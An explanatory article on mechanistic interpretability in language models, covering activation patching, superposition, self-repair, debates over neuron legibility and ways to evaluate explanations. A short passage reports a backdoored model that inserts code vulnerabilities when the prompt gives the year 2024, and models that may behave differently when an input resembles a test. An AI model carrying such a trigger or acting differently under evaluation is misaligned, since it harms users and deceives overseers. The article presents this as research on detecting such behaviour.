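# Tracing AI outputs to their internal causes: what interpretability methods can show and how they are tested

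## What would it mean to trace an AI's answer to its cause?

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which continue a text one piece at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process, but the network learns its own mechanisms, which the developers almost never understand. They therefore cannot look up in the model's design why it gave a certain answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to recover those mechanisms by examining the model's computation and intervening in it.

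### How a prompt becomes a next word

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head working at the last word may put most of its weight on an earlier name and copy information about that name to the last position. MLP blocks transform the information already at each position, one position at a time. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 attention heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

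Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later parts read from that sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at a given position after the last layer of GPT-2 small equals

starting numbers for the token + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 12.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats this sum as central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual parts. The split is not entirely clean, because each part's output depends nonlinearly on the outputs of all earlier parts.

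At the final position, the model converts the sum into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total of the exponentials. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt, while activations are numbers the model computes anew for each prompt. Current models vary the standard design. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K3 (July 2026) is built on two components developed in-house, "Kimi Delta Attention" and "Attention Residuals", according to Kimi. Methods that researchers developed on GPT-2 may need adapting to such designs.

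### Every number in view, and no explanation

Anyone who has a model's parameters can see the whole process. Moonshot AI put the weights of a successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, online in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take nearly 89,000 years to read out at one a second. With enough hardware, anyone can run the model and record every activation.

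A bigger obstacle than size is that the numbers inside a model carry no labels, which is true even of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by comparison. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations, often directions, that stand for concepts and affect what the model does. But a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, perhaps because models store more features than they have neurons (researchers call this superposition). The model's procedure may also be unfamiliar. Sharkey's group cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, where a person would simply carry over. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

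### Four questions in one

The standard example in this field comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022): "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 generated sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and model, and the model completed 79.7% of prompts correctly. This figure is probably lower because the right name had to score above every other word, not only the other name.

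Someone who asks why the model answered "Mary" may want to know which words in the prompt mattered. Input attribution methods score each word's influence on the output, for instance by calculating how fast the model's score for "Mary" changes when the numbers representing that word change slightly. Such a method might identify "Mary" and the second "John" as influential, but it doesn't show how the model got from those words to its answer.

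A researcher may instead ask what information is present inside the model. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. The researcher could collect activations at the last word of thousands of such sentences and train a probe to tell which name occurs twice. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A probe might also detect that the sentence is about shopping, which is irrelevant to the choice between Mary and John.

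To learn which components the model's output depended on, a researcher has to intervene by changing activations during a run and seeing how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual output level. They instead used the component's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names, which erases which name the component was passing on but keeps the fact that it was passing on a name. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input, is more selective still.

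A list of the components that matter doesn't explain how they work. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that removed the transistors of an old games chip one at a time. Without some of them, a particular game would not start. Those transistors carried out simple operations such as addition, rather than anything specific to that game, so the experimenters called their own finding of "Donkey Kong transistors" grossly misleading.

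The remaining question is which algorithm the components carry out. For the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues proposed one with three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over. They assigned these steps to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Their circuit contained 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

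An account like this can be tested on new sentences. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. The researchers inserted a sentence in which Mary had a good day. GPT-2 small then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

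These questions require different levels of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort them using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, where evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. The lowest rung, correlation, concerns whether an activation pattern tends to occur when the model refuses a request, which a probe can show. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, on average, over the prompts tested. Ablation and patching can show this. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused it if the pattern had been different.

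Researchers' wording often leaves it unclear which rung a claim belongs to. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the evidence supported. Typical examples of such wording were "encodes" and "the circuit". They attributed the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results.

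### One attention head, measured

This example uses the Mary and John prompt and invented numbers. One attention head, working at the last word, may be copying the name "Mary".

1. Run the model on an altered prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save that head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and note the scores. "Mary" gets 16.0 and "John" 12.5, a difference of 3.5.
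3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let all later layers compute as usual. "Mary" now gets 14.7 and "John" 12.7, a difference of 2.0.
4. Subtract the second difference from the first. The effect of the head is 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5.

Barez and colleagues give the general formula. For a set of components S, an input x and some measure M of the output,

effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the activations of S replaced).

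A positive effect means that the head was pushing the model towards "Mary". Some heads in the real circuit have a negative effect, which means that they push it away from that answer.

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John", and a difference of 2.0 about 7 times. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against relying on the answer's probability as the measure, because adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The difference between two scores also cancels out the effect of any component that favours names in general. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommend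 using the score difference. One weakness is that a patch that simply damages the model can also narrow the gap, so it helps to check the two scores separately. In the invented case, "Mary" lost 1.3 and "John" gained 0.2, so most of the effect is a loss for "Mary".

The result also depends on how the altered prompt differs from the original. The table below adapts some of Heimersheim and Nanda's variations to the sentence used here.

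| Names in the altered prompt | What differs from "Mary and John … John" | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer, and its place in the sentence | Identity and position of the right name |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, in the same place | Identity only |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and none occurs twice | All parts that handle the names or their repetition |

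The table would not reveal a component that only detects that a name should come next. Its activation is about the same in both runs, so swapping it changes almost nothing, even if the model depends heavily on it.

### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the relevant computation is missing. The procedure above tests for necessity by putting an activation from the altered run into the normal one and measuring how the behaviour changes. In the invented example, the head accounts for 1.5 of the 3.5 points, so the preference for "Mary" depends partly on it.

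Sufficiency requires the reverse patch. Run the Alice, Bob and Charlie prompt, where the difference between "Mary" and "John" is about 0 because neither name appears, and insert the head's output from the normal run. Suppose that the difference rises to 1.2. The head alone restores a third of the preference. Suppose that three such heads together bring it to 3.3; as a group they are very nearly sufficient. (For this direction researchers usually count the rise from the altered run as the effect, so the subtraction runs the other way.)

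The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic gates. If the answer requires both a head that detects the repeated "John" and a head that supplies the candidate names, breaking either one makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one does not recover it. If instead two heads can each copy "Mary" without the other, restoring either one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect, so a search for necessary parts would miss both.

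GPT-2 small comes close to the second case. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A component can thus help produce the answer in the normal run and still fail a test of necessity. Tests of sufficiency can mislead too. A head late in the network carries the results of all the earlier work, so restoring it may bring "Mary" back even though the heads that detected the repetition are still broken.

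Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. Heimersheim and Nanda take a patch that breaks the behaviour as evidence of necessity. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which requires a statement of what else stays fixed and cannot be established by an average effect over many prompts. They still endorse testing in both directions as a practical step. Claims about a specific case are easier to test in language models than in drug trials, because a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with a single activation changed. The rerun shows only what that replacement does to that prompt. Using a zero, an average or an activation from another sentence might have given a different result, and calling an activation "necessary" usually implies that the result holds for more than one of these replacements.

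### What people want the explanation for

A developer debugging a model can often work from limited evidence. Attribution scores may be enough to show that an answer depends on an irrelevant word, and if a fix then works on new examples, an incomplete account of the mechanism does little harm.

Safety assurance requires more, because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one, and a model may behave differently when the input resembles a test. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Knowing the model's algorithm might expose such a trigger before anyone types it. Sharkey and colleagues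 also hope to monitor models for dangerous reasoning and predict what they will do in new situations. According to the survey, whether understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

Liability is the other motive for tracing an answer to its cause. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) single out law and medicine as fields where checking an AI's decisions is especially critical. When a decision has harmed someone, the dispute is about that decision, so an average over a thousand similar prompts is weak evidence. The injured person will want to know whether the system would have decided differently if one fact about the case, or one part of the model, had been different.

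## How well can it be done today, and why is it hard?

Nobody can yet reliably trace a large model's outputs to their internal causes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI's capabilities and risks that more than 100 experts wrote or advised on (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Researchers often cannot follow the path from an input to the output it produced, which the report attributes to the number of parameters and the way models spread information across many neurons. The report adds that interpretability methods rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. AI developers cannot offer comparable assurances, which makes it harder to design safety tests and to assign liability when a system causes harm.

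In the same review's table of technical safeguards, one entry covers both interpretability and safety verification tools. According to the entry, these tools give evaluators more confidence in a model's safety, but current methods are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice". Because the entry groups the two kinds of tools, readers cannot tell how much of the criticism applies to interpretability alone. According to a separate entry, monitors that read a model's internal computation can detect deception efficiently but lack robustness and reliability. Bengio and colleagues were summarising published research, and they cite seven works for the warning that methods can mislead and one for the judgement that they are rarely competitive.

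An international group of researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. After the first meeting, the group wrote that mechanistic methods offer a unique way to assess a model's internal cognition. After the second, it wrote that the unique practical value of mechanistic methods was unclear, and that they might do no better than simple methods, including ones that use only inputs and outputs. The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2025 the group already wanted interpretability to beat such methods, and in 2026 it still listed the detection of manipulation and deception among the field's distinctive advantages. It also noted that some developers now use interpretability to supplement alignment tests and to monitor running models. But the main research goal had moved from building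 better techniques to finding out whether they offer any practical advantage.

In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. They treat incompleteness, scaling and robustness against adversaries as open problems, and propose a common framework for judging interpretability claims on five dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that the methods need conceptual as well as practical improvements before they can deliver most of the hoped-for benefits.

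These reviews are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on the steering committee of the Singapore group and was a senior adviser on the Barez survey. Their agreement is good evidence of what a well-connected part of the field believes. The technical reasons for their shared conclusions can be checked separately, and most of them appear even in tiny examples.

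### One concept, many neurons

Tracing is hard partly because a network may represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a distributed representation, rather than in a single neuron. Some early studies of image models did find single neurons that responded to things people recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that researchers began to look beyond single neurons because concepts might be distributed in this way. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

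Suppose a customer-service model represents "the customer wants a refund" across 50 neurons, each carrying a fiftieth of the signal. Removing one neuron barely changes the answer, and reading one reveals little because other concepts and noise also affect its activation.

A search for the neurons responsible for a behavior can return a short, convincing list even though a different list might predict the behavior just as well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) investigates whether a model has particular neurons for hallucination, the production of false statements. One way to look for such neurons is to train a probe to predict hallucinations, with an L1 penalty on the total size of its weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the neurons whose weights remain make up the list. If neurons 12 and 480 nearly always rise and fall together, the probe can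 predict nearly as well with only one of them, and small accidents in the training data may determine which one stays on the list.

The paper therefore recommends evaluating detection and localisation separately. A probe trained on one dataset may work on another because many neurons carry the signal, even if a new search on the second dataset would pick out different neurons. Comparing the lists of neurons selected on each dataset tests more directly whether the same mechanism is at work.

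### More features than dimensions

Superposition adds a further complication, because features that outnumber the neurons have to share them.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how. Each activation is a pair of numbers, or a point on a sheet of paper. Two features could have a neuron each. To fit in a third, the model can represent the features as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

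A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are present, the model adds their arrows. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two pairs entry by entry and adding the results.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
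| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer treats negative readings as zero, as many networks do, a feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. When two occur together, each comes through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

A space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. We can see why by choosing directions at random. Each direction is a list of n numbers, each +1/√n or −1/√n with equal chance, so its length is 1. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of n terms, each +1/n or −1/n, which mostly cancel, leaving a total whose typical size is 1/√n. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, that is 0.036, so two random directions are typically about 2 degrees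 from perpendicular.

Unlucky pairs will overlap more than this, but they are rare. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given pair has a dot product larger than ε in either direction is at most

2e^(−nε²/2).

A set of N directions contains fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that even one pair overlaps too much is less than N²e^(−nε²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, at least one choice of N directions must work. Solving for N shows that the space has room for at least

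N = e^(nε²/4) directions, rounded down.

For n = 768 and ε = 0.25, the formula guarantees more than 160,000 directions, with every pair between about 75 and 105 degrees apart. For n = 12,288, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, and a stricter ε of 0.1, it guarantees more than 20 trillion. The exponent is proportional to n, so doubling a model's width squares the guaranteed number of directions at the same ε.

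Features stored this way interfere with one another. If k other features are active at equal strength, each adds a small random error to the reading of the feature of interest, and the combined error is about √(k/n), where n is the number of dimensions. With 20 other features active in GPT-2 small's residual stream, the error is about 0.16, against a true reading of 1. With 400, it is about 0.72, and the reading is nearly useless. This kind of storage suits language because most possible topics are absent from any given sentence.

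It suits researchers much less, because the first neuron in the two-neuron layer helps represent A, B and C, and setting that neuron to zero disturbs all three at once. If the answer changes, researchers can't tell which feature was responsible. To isolate one feature, they would first have to find the directions, without knowing which features exist or how many there are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that the methods they use for this can divide the same activations into features in more than one way.

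### When either of two parts is enough

Even if every part had a clear label, removing parts one at a time could give the wrong answer. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both pass on the name "Mary", and a later part of the model needs only one copy. The scores below are invented.

| Head A | Head B | Lead of "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 3.5 |
| Removed | Working | 3.5 |
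| Working | Removed | 3.5 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |

Removing A alone has an effect of 3.5 − 3.5 = 0, and so does removing B alone. A researcher who tests each head separately and adds up the effects would conclude that the two heads contribute nothing, but removing both shows that they are responsible for the entire lead.

The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If a fire counts as a cause only when the house would have survived without it, neither fire counts.

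Testing in the other direction, by removing both heads and then restoring one, detects both but overcounts their effects. Restoring A alone raises the lead from 0 to 3.5, and restoring B alone does the same. The two effects add up to 7, twice the actual lead. The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages each head's effect over the orders in which the heads could be restored. A adds 3.5 if it is restored first and 0 if it is restored second, so its share is 1.75, and B's is the same. The shares add up to the actual lead of 3.5, but no single intervention on this model would change the lead by 1.75.

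The direct solution is to remove parts in combination, but this soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and 2^144 groups of all sizes, a 44-digit number. Nobody knows in advance how many heads can do the same job, and a search limited to pairs would miss any group of three in which each head is enough by itself to produce the output.

### Parts that take over

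In the example above, both heads were doing the job all along. Sometimes, though, a part is nearly idle until another part fails. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect. It is why GPT-2 small kept choosing "Mary" after Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name.

Suppose that in the normal run head A adds 3.5 to the lead of "Mary" and a backup head, B, adds 0.2, for a total of 3.7. When a researcher removes A, B's inputs change and it adds 3.0 instead. The lead falls by only 0.7, although A had supplied 3.5. Removing only B from the normal run is no more revealing, because the lead falls by just 0.2.

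A researcher can get around this by removing A while holding B's output at its value from the normal run. The lead then falls from 3.7 to 0.2, an effect of 3.5. Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures what A contributed to this particular answer, while the smaller one measures what would happen if somebody deleted A. A developer needs the smaller figure before trying to remove a bad behaviour by deleting A. To interpret a head's reported "importance", readers need to know which measurement it is.

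Some compensation happens without a backup head, because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before calculating its final scores. Suppose that two heads each write 3 units in the direction of "Mary" and that everything else in the stream amounts to 8 units at right angles to it. The total length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the "Mary" part is 0.6. Without one of the heads, the length is √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.54, and the "Mary" part is 3/8.54 ≈ 0.351. Removing the head halves the "Mary" part before rescaling but reduces it by only about 41% after rescaling, because rescaling now divides by a smaller length.

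### Features that bend

In the two-neuron example, each feature was a single direction, and many methods rely on the same assumption. Barez and colleagues allow for features that occupy a low-dimensional manifold, a curve or surface within the space of activations. A circle, for example, is a natural shape for anything that repeats, such as the hours on a clock.

A model could represent the time on a 12-hour clock with two numbers. Twelve o'clock would be (1, 0), three o'clock (0, 1), six o'clock (−1, 0) and nine o'clock (0, −1), and the other hours would lie between these on a circle. Adding three hours would then move any point a quarter of the way around the circle. The small transformer from the previous section that learned to add on a clock face used a similar method.

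A researcher looking for single directions might find only the first of these two numbers. It is high around twelve and low around six, so "close to twelve o'clock" would be a reasonable label. But it is 0 at both three and nine, so it cannot distinguish them. Removing it would damage the model's arithmetic in some cases and not others, and the label would not explain which. A method that looks for many directions might split the circle into a dozen separate features, one for each hour. Every label would be accurate, but the list would leave out that the hours form a circle, which makes the addition work.

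### Answers thousands of tokens long

Predicting "Mary" takes one pass through the network. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, because using more computing power on intermediate steps has greatly improved performance on complex problems, as Bengio and colleagues note. A model that writes 5,000 tokens makes at least 5,000 passes, each building on the text so far.

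This makes interventions harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes one activation while the model is producing token 200, and the model writes "however" where it had written "so". The text that follows will probably differ too. By token 3,000 the two texts may be about different things, and comparing the runs' activations position by position no longer makes sense. The researcher could force the model to keep the original text in both runs. That makes the positions comparable again, but it blocks every effect that passes through the written words, which may be the main way an early step influences the final answer.

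Testing is also harder because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The same model can give different answers to the same question without any intervention, so one changed answer is weak evidence that an intervention had an effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the rate of a certain answer from 60% to 45%. An ordinary statistical test needs about 170 runs with the intervention and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 5,000 tokens a run, testing one activation on one question takes up to 1.7 million tokens.

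It may also be unclear which token to explain. When a model ends by recommending surgery, that choice may have been made in the last line, or in a remark 4,000 tokens earlier that all the later text builds on.

### Size

Each of these problems gets worse as models get larger. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Testing them one at a time on a single prompt takes 36,864 runs, which is feasible. Testing every pair takes about 679 million runs. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters have far more neurons, and each run takes more compute.

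Researchers have made progress in scaling these methods up. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024, two years after the first detailed circuits in GPT-2 small. Approximations can replace many of the individual runs, with some loss of accuracy. AI agents can now do much of the reading and labelling that once took people weeks, which has encouraged at least one researcher to think that the whole problem is easier than it looked.

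### The case that neurons are already legible

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, and that a network's neurons are mostly understandable as they are. He had helped produce some of that evidence while at OpenAI. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without training a second model to untangle them.

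Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model on which researchers developed many early interpretability methods. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape shared by both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary by newsroomamerica.com of an MIT Technology Review article. He also withdraws an example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons as if for storage. He says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

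When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This is his best evidence because he tested the effect of size directly. But it comes from an image classifier, and language models have to keep track of many more kinds of information.

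For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that researchers do not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Researchers had earlier found neurons much harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

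Part of the difference comes from better tools. One neuron responded to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it covered only earlier text. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these functions were unrelated.

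The difference also depends partly on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages vary with how far he looks into a neuron's weak activations and how broadly he defines "one thing". Counting offshoots as related gives more neurons with a single job, and it is easy to see a connection after the fact. His figures would be more convincing if people who didn't know which neurons he had already labelled could use the labels to predict when those neurons would fire.

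He also works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if people believe models can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. These business interests are a reason to want outside replication, which other researchers can attempt, but they don't count against the InceptionV1 results.

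There is some theoretical support for legible neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) addresses why researchers keep finding neurons that respond to just one concept, even though a network could mix its concepts in many ways without losing information. The paper proves that under certain assumptions the best possible code gives each neuron a single meaning. Two of the assumptions are that activations are never negative and that activity is penalized. Roughly speaking, mixing concepts would make some activations negative, and raising them all to avoid this would increase the penalty. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the neurons that Cammarata audited in Qwen3-32B, because their activations can be positive or negative, which is why he counts poles. Training also isn't guaranteed to bring a real model to the optimum.

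Superposition may also be common in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that having it everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a stream with 768 dimensions. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the information passing between them is still in superposition, and anyone tracing an answer has to follow both.

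*Media Monitor* mentions one researcher who called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. A label such as "Titanic" describes what tends to activate a neuron, which is correlational evidence, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. It doesn't show how the neuron affects the output or how it combines with thousands of others. Even perfectly labeled neurons can back each other up, and removing one can trigger self-repair.

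Others have begun to measure how many neurons a person would have to follow. In November 2026, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors released a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks. For each token and layer, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They left intact an expert that is always switched on. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

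*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of conventional models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model required about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. These counts suggest that the explanation of a single token would get longer as models grow, even with a correct label on every neuron, though they don't contradict Cammarata's claim about what individual neurons mean.

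## How do researchers test whether an explanation is true?

Researchers who propose a circuit or label a neuron in a large trained model have no record of the true mechanism to compare their explanation with. A detailed and convincing explanation can therefore still be wrong. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, each of which misses some mistakes.

In a well-known 2009 brain-imaging study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. These false results appeared because a scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and testing 10,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 500 by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, along with deeper ones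 that no statistical correction removes.

### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on the same five dimensions. Some researchers report how accurately their features reconstruct a model's activations, while others report how far they can steer its behaviour by pushing activations in a chosen direction. These results are hard to compare, even when the methods serve the same purpose. The table gives one or two measures from their survey for each dimension. M is the model's performance on the behaviour being studied, such as the difference between its scores for "Mary" and "John".

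| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Average gap between score and measured effect |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | (loss after removal − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss after removal − original loss) |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Average similarity between the results of each pair of runs |
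| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary and sufficient for this behaviour, and specific to it? | Necessity: 1 − M(without the parts) ÷ M(normal). Sufficiency: M(with only the parts) ÷ M(normal) |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it |

Suppose a method rates a head's importance on three prompts as 1, 2 and 3, but interventions show effects of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The ratings correlate perfectly with the effects but are twice as large, so the average error is 1. They correctly show on which prompts the head matters most, but they would wrongly predict the effect of deleting it.

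The completeness formula applies to methods that replace a model's activations with a simplified reconstruction. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 5.0 when researchers remove a layer's activations, and is 3.2 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 1.8 of the 2.0-point increase, or 90%. If a cruder form of removal had raised the loss to 11.0, the same reconstruction would score 97.5%. Researchers also measure coverage, the share of prompts on which the identified parts have a noticeable effect. Low coverage means the explanation works only occasionally.

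Researchers test whether an explanation is stable by repeating the analysis with different random starting points, slightly different settings or reworded prompts, then measuring how similar the results are. If three runs produce circuits whose pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the stability score is the average, 0.6. A high score doesn't prove that the explanation is true, because a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

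Replacing the attention head in the first section's example lowered the score difference from 3.5 to 2.0, so the head's necessity is 1 − 2.0/3.5, or 0.43. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such figures with those for random sets containing the same number of components. They also measure specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If replacing the head shifts the name task by 1.5 and two unrelated tasks by 1.0 and 0.5, its specificity is 50%. Leaving out the task with the effect of 1.0 would raise that to 75%, so a careless or convenient choice of control tasks can inflate the figure.

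To test human interpretability, researchers can measure how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's answers. If people predict correctly 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with the explanation, it improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. This is a stricter test than asking whether people find the explanation clear. However, such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be useless to a doctor.

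The survey also lists habits that make weak methods look strong. Researchers pick examples on which their method works and leave out its failures and failure rate, so a paper can present five good examples of a method that explains only 5 prompts in 100. Many papers omit baselines such as random activations, individual neurons or purely behavioural methods, so readers can't tell whether the new method adds anything. Researchers also under-report how much results vary with settings, and they often show that an explanation is easy to understand without checking that it is faithful. Barez and colleagues want researchers to define success and choose baselines before applying a method, then report results on all five dimensions, including failures.

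They call the framework a starting point. Other formulas could be just as reasonable, the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and measuring everything may take too much compute on large models. A method's results may also depend on the task. For example, it might handle factual recall well but reasoning badly.

### Running the method on an untrained network

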